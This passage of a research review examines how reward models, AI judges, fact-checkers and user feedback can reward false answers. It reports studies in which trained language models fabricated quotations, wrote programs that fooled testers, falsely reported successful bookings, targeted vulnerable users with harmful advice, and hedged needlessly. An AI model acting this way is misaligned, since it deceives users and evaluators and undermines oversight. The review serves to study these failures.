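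Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but this comparison did not use hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. Hedged answers may lose because they are wrong more often, rather than because evaluators dislike hedging. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice exam questions, answers expressing certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers only 32%.

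People can learn how much to trust a system's expressions of confidence if they find out which answers were right. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants played 50 rounds for points and learned the result after each one. When the system's expressions of confidence matched its accuracy, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In a version where the system was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, participants relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time. The system's confidence was accurate in the remaining rounds, but participants made the right choice in only 86% of them. A labeller who never learns which answers were wrong cannot make even this partial adjustment.

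### Agreement with a mistaken user

A wrong answer can also win approval by agreeing with what the user believes. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained why, while another argued persuasively that the user was right.

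To make the false responses as convincing as possible, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive readers subtly, generated 4,096 responses for each misconception, and used a reward model to choose the best one. Crowdworkers then compared the false response with the correction, without looking anything up. Five people judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed cannot explain why they sometimes chose the false response. They may have found its argument convincing.

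Sharma and colleagues gave the same pairs to the reward model that Anthropic, an AI company, had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The model usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare remark such as "I don't think that's right", the false response scored higher 95% of the time. Short true answers did much worse than long ones, which suggests that abstentions may score poorly too, since they are usually short.

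The 45% figure needs some caution because Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their "misconceptions" may be true. They ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave of each statement being true, so any true statements would tend to end up in the hardest group. Preferring the "false" response to those statements would not be a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues also tested using a reward model to select answers. For each misconception, they generated up to 4,096 responses from the model they had instructed to deceive, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, increases the reward without changing the model that writes the answers. Selecting from more responses made the chosen ones more truthful, because the reward model scored truthful responses higher more often than not. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses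 still failed to refute the false belief. Choosing a truthful response whenever the sample contained one would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a false response higher than an available truthful one.

The same reward model selected more truthful responses when the conversation began with a request to judge facts regardless of the user's beliefs. This suggests that the reward model could detect some of the falsehoods but gave other qualities more weight.

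The comparisons used to train reward models also slightly favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

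*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. An evaluator who favours agreement with a correct user is not rewarding a falsehood, so a general preference for agreement overstates the incentive to mislead.

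### Reward models and stated confidence

A reward model may exaggerate a mild preference in its training data. Zhou and colleagues used the open reward model trained on their four datasets to score the opening words of answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between a plain opening and a hedge implies that the plain one would win about 99.7% of comparisons. People had chosen hedged texts only 9% less often. The reward model scored fragments and people compared whole texts, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the reward model's penalty for hedging seems far larger than people's.

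Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test by varying only the confidence score attached to an answer. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each answer, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. A popular open reward model consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the rejected one from its pair. So did a model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, both models chose the worse answer much more often than they did before the scores were added.

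Since the answers were identical, their quality cannot explain these preferences. The confidence scores were random, so the reward models also rewarded claims of certainty that had no evidence behind them. The test does not measure how the reward models score natural phrases such as "I think".

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. In PPO-M, developers fine-tune the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that evaluators had chosen and low stated confidence on answers they had rejected. In PPO-C, the reward model stays the same. The algorithm removes the confidence statement, scores the answer alone, and then computes

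r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the score of the answer alone, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, full confidence adds one point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, these effects reverse.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two small open models, and tested them on six datasets. The table shows the Llama results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Discrimination is the probability that the model states higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

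| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.59 |
| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.58 |
| PPO with questions about confidence, uncorrected reward model | 77.5% | 22.2 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues' results for standard PPO are mixed, although they write that it made calibration worse. In the setting shown here, it reduced calibration error on four of the six datasets. The bias did more harm when training included questions that asked for a confidence score, which let the policy increase its reward by raising that score. A model trained this way with an uncorrected reward model had a larger calibration error than the starting model on five of the six datasets.

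Both corrections reduced the error, but on CommonsenseQA stated confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than it had been before PPO. The corrections mainly brought average confidence closer to overall accuracy. They also rely on preferences rather than known correct answers, so if the reward model gives a persuasive falsehood an above-average score, PPO-C will add a bonus for stating it with certainty.

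### AI judges

The verdicts of general-purpose AI judges also depend on wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested AI judges on answers with and without expressions of certainty or doubt, and found a bias against answers that contained either. Human judges, who were given the correct answer, showed no such bias in a sample of 100 cases. If people who know the right answer ignore hedges, any dislike of hedges among ordinary labellers may come partly from not knowing which answer is right.

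Audits of AI judges on factual errors disagree about whether the judges are too lenient or too strict. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, reports that 60–65% of the mistakes made by its three best judges came from accepting a wrong answer, so their mistakes were more often lenient than strict. This figure is a share of the judges' mistakes, so it does not give their false-approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accepted.

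*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite pattern when an AI judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The table compares the judge's verdicts with those of human raters, who had the official answers and the relevant documents.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| AI judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the humans in 88.3% of cases. It accepted 85% of the answers that the humans considered correct (61.2 out of 72.0) and only 3% of those they considered incorrect (0.9 out of 28.0). Some of the correct answers it rejected were not specific enough. A judge like this gives little reward for bluffing, but training with it may lead a policy to add detail, which creates more chances to be wrong.

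Whether the judge has reliable information probably matters a great deal. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that a judge without a reference answer must rely on its own knowledge, so it may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible fabrication and may hallucinate a reason for its verdict. The paper proposes accepting a verdict only when the judge is confident enough, and retrieving evidence otherwise. In its tests, retrieval let judges decide many more cases while keeping their error rate under control.

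An answer can be factually correct but poorly reasoned. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on a Polish qualifying exam in public procurement law. Their answers were factually correct 72% of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. Human assessors described fluent, professional answers that contained "cardinal errors", and an AI judge's grades differed substantially from the human assessors' grades.

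Using several judges helps less than expected because different judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised judging models with three general-purpose language models. One specialised judge made 92 errors on HealthBench, a test based on health conversations. The three language models repeated 55.8% of those errors, compared with the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. In another comparison, the median verdict of the three language models was also wrong in 73 of 84 cases where a specialised judge had made an error with high confidence. A policy that learned to mislead one of these judges would often mislead the others too.

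### How automatic fact-checking works

Automatic fact-checkers judge a long answer in four steps. Suppose a model writes:

*Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won it again in 1911, and remains an inspiration.*

1. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model rewrites the text as short statements that make sense alone: Curie was born in Warsaw; she was born in 1867; she shared the 1903 physics prize; she won the physics prize in 1911; she remains an inspiration.
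2. **Retrieve evidence.** The program searches Wikipedia or the web for text about each claim.
3. **Label each claim.** A language model compares the claim with the evidence. The first three claims are supported. The fourth is not, because the 1911 prize was for chemistry.
4. **Combine the labels into a score.** The simplest score is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used measure of this kind. It scores each answer by the fraction of its claims that are supported, then averages over the prompts that the model answers. If the source does not call Curie an inspiration, her biography scores 3/5. Like other measures of precision, it does not penalise a model for abstaining or writing little.

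SAFE, a later method, checks facts by searching Google. Researchers report its results with a score that, like VeriScore's, combines precision with the number of supported facts. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows SAFE's procedure, sets the expected number of supported facts at 100 and asks models for as many details as possible.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticise both methods for assuming that every claim can be proved true or false. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so it would ignore the remark about inspiration and give Curie's biography a precision of 3/4, or 75%. Luo and colleagues set the expected number of supported claims at the median for all models' answers in the same subject area, so an answer's score depends partly on how much other models wrote.

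The procedure is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), the average answer has 14 sentences and contains 23 verifiable claims. VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 more calls to check them, which takes about 100 seconds in total. InstructGPT's last training stage used about 31,000 prompts, and checking one answer to each, one after another, would take 36 days. This gives developers a reason to use faster checkers in training, even if they are less thorough.

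### Where fact-checkers go wrong

A fact-checker's accuracy depends on every step, but most tests cover only one. Song and colleagues had people compare the claims that different methods extract from eight kinds of long text, and people found VeriScore's claims more sensible than the others. This supports VeriScore's first step, extracting claims, but does not show that its final labels are right.

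*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that the labelling step was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% accurate on long ones, in a test with 500 claims. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions on a separate set of examples. If VeriScore labelled claims with 94% accuracy, an answer with 23 claims would contain about 1.4 wrong labels on average. This matters most for accurate answers, because when only one claim is false, the wrong labels may outnumber the real errors.

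Some labels are wrong because the chosen source does not cover the claim. FActScore measures whether that source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A correct fact about a little-known scientist may be missing from Wikipedia, and FActScore would then count it the same as an invented one. A policy trained on this score would earn more reward by writing about well-documented facts, even if it could state others correctly.

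Other mistakes come from separating a claim from its context. In the Curie example, "won it again in 1911" is false if "it" means the physics prize, but true if the program takes "it" to mean a Nobel Prize. VeriScore gives its extraction model the full answer to reduce such mistakes. The program can also make an accurate sentence look false, for example by turning "critics accused the mayor of taking bribes" into "the mayor took bribes". And if it drops "possibly" from a date, the model gets no credit for hedging.

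The choice of source also changes the result. *FactAlign* replaced Google with Wikipedia and compared the results with SAFE's. The counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 and the counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The paper describes this effect as very small, but agreement was weaker on unsupported claims, which matter most for detecting fabrication, and a correlation between totals does not show that the two versions reject the same claims.

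A checker can make mistakes even when it has the right source. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) tested two language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, on checking claims against tables of data. Llama 3.3 often labelled claims false because they contained rounded numbers, until the researchers changed its instructions. Most of the claims that Qwen3 labelled false also involved small rounding differences. Llama 3.3 still answered "not enough information" for 8.6% of claims, often because of how the researchers had presented the data.

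*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and statements in the source do not conflict. Each of these assumptions can fail. The second fails, for example, when an answer about a medicine contains nineteen true details and one invented dose. The answer scores 95%, although the dose could do more harm than the rest of the answer could do good.

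Many of these mistakes lower the score of true claims rather than raise the score of false ones. Fact-checkers also judge short claims apart from the surrounding prose, so an authoritative tone should influence them less than it influenced the crowdworkers. If the evidence itself is wrong, that advantage disappears, because even a careful program will then label a false claim as supported.

### From a biased judgement to a trained policy

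A bias in an evaluator's judgement creates an incentive to exploit it, but a policy may not learn to do so. The bias may be outweighed either by other things the evaluator rewards, including accuracy, or by the drift penalty.

Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses from an ordinary assistant reduced two forms of sycophancy: agreeing with a user's suggested answer, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, the assistant became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot have caused all of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that training on preferences plays only a secondary role in sycophancy.

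An evaluator's error rates may also change during training. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses mathematically how a judge's error rates can depend on the outputs it reads, and concludes that error rates measured on one AI agent cannot in general be applied to another. The paper does not yet include tests with live AI judges. If the conclusion holds for them, the legal judge that accepted only 3% of GPT-4o's wrong answers might accept a much larger share from a model trained to win its approval.

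## Training experiments that use human preferences as the reward

To find out whether a policy learns to exploit its evaluators' mistakes, researchers have to train one and check how accurate its answers are before and after training. An early comparison mostly found fewer falsehoods after training on human preferences. A later experiment measured accuracy and evaluators' approval separately and found that only approval rose, but critics found serious problems in its set-up.

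### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the pretrained model they had started from. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that includes some chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It kept most of this advantage on the questions that were not chosen for that reason.

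The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was an exception, doing slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Yet labellers preferred its outputs to those of the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters, so training greatly increased approval without making this model more truthful.

The figures of 41% and 21% come from the labellers' marks, so they too depend on human judgement. The labellers probably missed fewer errors than the crowdworkers whom Hosking and colleagues studied, because they had the source text in front of them. But by Goldberg's argument, imitating good answers on such tasks does not teach a model to make things up, so we can conclude little from these tasks about questions that a model must answer from memory.

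The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because InstructGPT had learned from answers written by labellers before reinforcement learning began. Ouyang and colleagues add that the test prompts came from customers who had written them for instruction-following models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

InstructGPT's hedging suggests that instructions to labellers can change what a policy learns. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT tended to choose this reply over a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at doing so. But InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, which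 raised the approval rate for hedges.

A hedged answer can still contain fabrications. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT credited unnamed experts with the theory that a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported it. A labeller who rewards caution might approve of that caveat and overlook the invented experts.

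Ouyang and colleagues suggested combining their training with methods that target truthfulness, such as WebGPT. WebGPT and GopherCite gave raters quoted evidence to check. The quotations should make some errors easier to catch, because a rater can compare a claim with a passage instead of searching for one. Quoted evidence helps less if the policy invents the quotation or leaves out the sentence that matters, and Wen and colleagues saw policies do both.

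### An experiment that separates approval from correctness

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks where they could check correctness automatically. The first was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

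They used three rewards:

- **A task-specific reward model for QuALITY.** It learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study of AI debate.
- **A general reward model for QuALITY.** It learned from 38,716 comparisons made on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts and choose the better of two models' replies.
- **A simple rule for APPS.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

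The rule for APPS imitates how people judge programs. In a pilot study, evaluators judged programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness was lower, at 0.49.

Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for APPS. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate good answers, then trained it with PPO. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after PPO without knowing which was which.

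Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the QuALITY answers. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage on screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the APPS programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval.

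The table shows the results for samples of 250 questions. Correctness barely rose in any of the three conditions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

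After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, a higher error rate than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after PPO. The rise therefore cannot be due to the policy learning to answer the easier questions and getting only the harder ones wrong. Each condition had about 100 such questions, so each rate has a sampling error of roughly five points. The starting policy's rate also differed between the two QuALITY conditions, at 41.0% and 46.7%. Variation of this size does not easily explain increases of 18 to 24 points.

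Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, made more errors after the policy was trained, so a few gullible evaluators did not cause the rise in errors. Evaluators did not put in less effort after training. On QuALITY they used their full three minutes both before and after training, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training).

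Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward, to check whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false-approval rate rose much less than in the main experiments. On QuALITY, this reward did not train the policy to improve its arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure".

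### How the trained policies misled evaluators

Wen and colleagues read the outputs alongside the evaluators' explanations. On QuALITY, the policies fabricated evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

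The trained policy also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. After training, the flaws were more often subtle errors about cause and effect.

On APPS, incorrect programs from the starting policy usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one example, the evaluator caught the error in the starting policy's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the error in the trained policy's program, which passed only 26.8%.

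The trained policy's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Any improvement in writing would produce some of these changes. An argument that no longer contradicts itself is more persuasive whether its conclusion is true or false. The higher false-approval rate therefore doesn't show that the policy learned a special skill of deceiving people, but either way, readers have lost clues that used to reveal errors.

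Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% at separating flawed programs from sound ones, where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues trained a more flexible version and tried many settings, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF policy.

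This failure has at least two possible explanations. The policy might represent its errors internally in a form the probe could not detect, or it might not represent them as errors at all. A better probe would help only in the first case.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and repeated part of the training. They had planned to extend the work to AI feedback, but became suspicious when each of their trained QuALITY policies chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

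Chandna and colleagues found that during PPO, both QuALITY reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. Without the story, the reward models had no way to distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so their scores had to depend largely on how convincing the argument sounded. They write that the original paper never mentions this. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

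The policy saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

In 88% of the stories, there wasn't enough information to answer the question. A policy that answered correctly whenever it had enough information, and otherwise guessed between the two options, would be right on 12% + 44% = 56% of questions. The original policy started at about 52%, so PPO could hardly have increased its accuracy, even with a perfect reward. However, the policy could always get a higher reward by making its arguments sound better.

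The control experiment complicates this explanation, because correctness did rise when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. But Wen and colleagues do not mention the shortening in their paper, so readers cannot tell how much of each story the policy received in that experiment.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model on QuALITY. This time they gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts to ask the policy to reason before choosing an answer. The original policy had chosen first and argued afterwards. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories again.

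| Run | Policy | Story shown to policy | Story shown to reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, repeated | Llama 2 7B | First 482 tokens | None | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| All three changes | Llama 3.1 8B | Full | Full | Reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| New model and prompts only | Llama 3.1 8B | Shortened | None | Accuracy stayed near chance, but no reward hacking |

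The second run reversed the original finding. The policy started at chance and learned to answer most questions correctly, with a reward model trained on general preferences. When both the policy and the reward model had access to the truth, the policy could earn reward by becoming more accurate.

In the third run, Chandna and colleagues removed the stories again, but the reward hacking did not return. This conflicts with a statement in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too, but the researchers did not test these separately.

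One possible explanation is that the reward model treated quotations differently. Its new prompt described a system that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and warned against trusting unmarked quotations. If the system was still marking quotations in the third run, the reward model could have penalised invented ones without access to the story.

The definition of reward hacking also affects the conclusion. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the reward rose while accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues were also concerned about policies that earn more reward without becoming more accurate. A run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays near chance would fit Wen and colleagues' description but not Chandna and colleagues' definition.

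### The reply and what survives

The original authors reply that the missing information was part of the design. People with limited time cannot check every claim against a long article, and a reward model that cannot see the story imitates this realistic weakness. They still consider misleading human evaluators an unintended result, because they had not rewarded it and they think the reward model differs enough from real people. They also say that widely used reinforcement learning software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem.

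This defence works better for the reward model than for the policy. Human supervisors often know less than the system they supervise, and an experiment can reasonably imitate that by limiting what the reward model sees. But the policy is not the supervisor, and hiding most of the story from it makes an honest, well-supported answer impossible on most questions, leaving few such answers for training to reward instead of bluffs. Even the reward model had less help than the people it was supposed to imitate. In the debate study that supplied its training data, judges also lacked the full story, but they could use a tool that verified quotations, and in some conditions they heard arguments from both sides.

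The critique by Chandna and colleagues is limited because they reran only one of the three conditions and recruited no human evaluators. They also did not retrain the task-specific reward model, although it seems at least as vulnerable to the same objection because it had learned its judgements without the stories.

They raise a weaker objection to the APPS experiment. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming. APPS is therefore the stronger half of the original evidence, although its reward was a rule that imitated human testing rather than a model trained on preferences.

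Nobody has overturned the human evaluations, in which people who had the full story and money at stake accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies than from the starting ones. So if a reward depends on how convincing an argument sounds, and the policy usually cannot find the right answer, RLHF can produce arguments that also mislead people who have the evidence but little time to check it. The QuALITY results do not show that this happens when the policy can find the right answer.

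The corrected run doesn't settle that either, because its policy still got 28% of the questions wrong and nobody measured how often people would have accepted those answers. The policy may have made fewer errors that were each harder to detect. If the starting policy was wrong on 51% of questions and evaluators accepted 45% of those errors, they would accept a wrong answer on about 23% of all questions. At an error rate of 28%, they would have to accept 82% of the errors to reach the same figure. In this invented example, the false-approval rate could rise well above 45% and readers would still end up with fewer false beliefs.

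### A judge that is wrong about fruit

A policy that can find the right answer may still learn to give a wrong one if the evaluator consistently prefers it. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) tested this with an AI judge whose mistakes they chose. They took questions from MultiRC, a reading test in which each question follows a short passage, and used GPT-4 to write additional passages and questions about fruit. They trained two judges from Llama 2 7B, one on correct labels and the other on labels reversed for every fruit question. The second judge approved false answers about fruit and true answers about everything else.

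Hofstätter and colleagues trained some policies with reinforcement learning, using the biased judge's estimated probability that an answer was true as the reward. They trained others to imitate answers that the judge approved. They varied the share of fruit questions in the training data from zero to 100%, and used the accurate judge to measure truthfulness on new questions.

The policies learned to give false answers about fruit, even though the passage usually contained the true answer. After reading that apples are round, a trained GPT-3.5 answered that they are square, and it repeated the claim when the user asked whether it was sure. It also retracted true answers about fruit when a user questioned them, although nobody had trained it to respond to such follow-ups.

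Larger models were better at limiting their false answers to questions about fruit, and they learned this pattern from fewer fruit questions. GPT-3.5 got about as much approval from the biased judge whether fruit questions made up 25% or 75% of its training data. GPT-Neo-2.7B, a much smaller model, needed the higher share to do well. More capable models may therefore learn to exploit an evaluator's blind spot from fewer examples.

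When all the training questions were about fruit, Llama 2 7B also gave false answers on other topics. It answered only 15% of the test questions truthfully, although half of them had nothing to do with fruit. Showing it two correctly answered examples before each question raised that share to 48%, so the training had not erased its ability to answer correctly.

These results show what a policy can learn from a perfectly consistent error. Human mistakes are less regular, and it may be much harder for a policy to learn from an evaluator who misses some false dates and catches others. The experiments also used a small AI model to measure truthfulness, and that model makes mistakes too. Hofstätter and colleagues use individual examples to argue that the policies often did not believe their false answers, but they did not measure how often.

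### Training on simulated users

Developers can also train a model on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which costs less than paying annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what such training might teach a model. Micah Carroll, one of the paper's two lead authors, also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, so his objections to that experiment do not come from doubting the general risk.

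AI models, rather than real people, played the users and rated the replies. The model being trained was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. After each round of conversations, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization was used to train it to give replies more like those with high ratings and less like those with low ones. This method learns from individual ratings and does not need the paired comparisons used in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

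In the scenario closest to fabrication, the policy tries to book a ticket with a tool that returns an error. The user sees only the policy's reply, not the error. Simulated users tended to give negative ratings when the policy mentioned the error and positive ones when it claimed success. With training, the policy learned to report bookings that did not exist. Lang and colleagues had left such self-reports out of their mathematical model.

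The policy also learned less direct ways to avoid a bad rating. Sometimes it ignored the failed attempt and asked for more details. Other times it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful replies from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false confirmations, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, and the filter often did not flag those replies as harmful. Counting only false statements would have missed this new behaviour.

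A second precaution was to mix standard safety data into the training. This did not reduce harmful behaviour by much, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the policy's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might think the problem had gone away.

Another experiment tested whether a policy would treat users differently. In simulated therapy conversations, some users gave high ratings when the policy encouraged harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful habits only in those users, while giving the others appropriate advice. On the public tests, this policy scored the same as the original model.

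This behaviour is harmful advice rather than fabrication, but a policy could in principle learn to fabricate just as selectively, inventing references only for people who seem unlikely to check them. An average false-approval rate would then hide the problem. If 2% of users accept every fabrication and the rest accept 10% of them, the average is 11.8%, close to the rate for careful users.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models of different sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama. The main uncertainty is whether real people would give such ratings. This seems plausible in the booking scenario, because users cannot see the failed tool call and nearly everyone prefers a confirmed ticket to an error message. For the therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues claim only that a small minority of users might behave this way.

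### How paid annotators differ from users

A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot adapt to one person's weaknesses and can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. A user reveals much more, through the wording of a question, earlier messages or details that the system has stored about them, so Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to exploit than users. They cite the results of Wen and colleagues as a conservative estimate of what could happen with real users, but Carroll later helped to uncover flaws that make this estimate much less reliable.

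Developers also have more control over annotators than over ordinary users. They can screen annotators, tell them to put truth ahead of agreement, give them source material and pay them more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues did much of this. After a training phase, they dropped 10 of their first 45 QuALITY evaluators, those with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed blindly with the policy's arguments. Ordinary users get no such instructions, and they may want a particular answer to be true.

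Users have one advantage over annotators, because they sometimes find out later whether a response was true. A traveller who turns out not to have a valid ticket knows that the booking confirmation was false, while an annotator who read the same conversation might never learn this. But the traveller has probably already given the confirmation a thumbs-up, so training on immediate ratings would reward it. If developers asked for a rating after the trip, the reward would reflect whether the booking existed.

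The two groups also overlap. Some annotators hold their own conversations with a model before rating it, which gives the policy clues about them. On Chatbot Arena, which supplied the data for the general reward model, people judge replies to their own prompts. They can recognise a wrong answer if they ask about something they already know, but otherwise they have no way to tell.

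## Training experiments on short answers: rewarding correctness, abstention and stated confidence

When a question has one known answer, an evaluator can check the model's answer against it, so a confident argument or an invented quotation earns no extra reward. The developer still has to decide how to score "I don't know" and whether to check anything besides the final answer.

### Rewarding only correct answers

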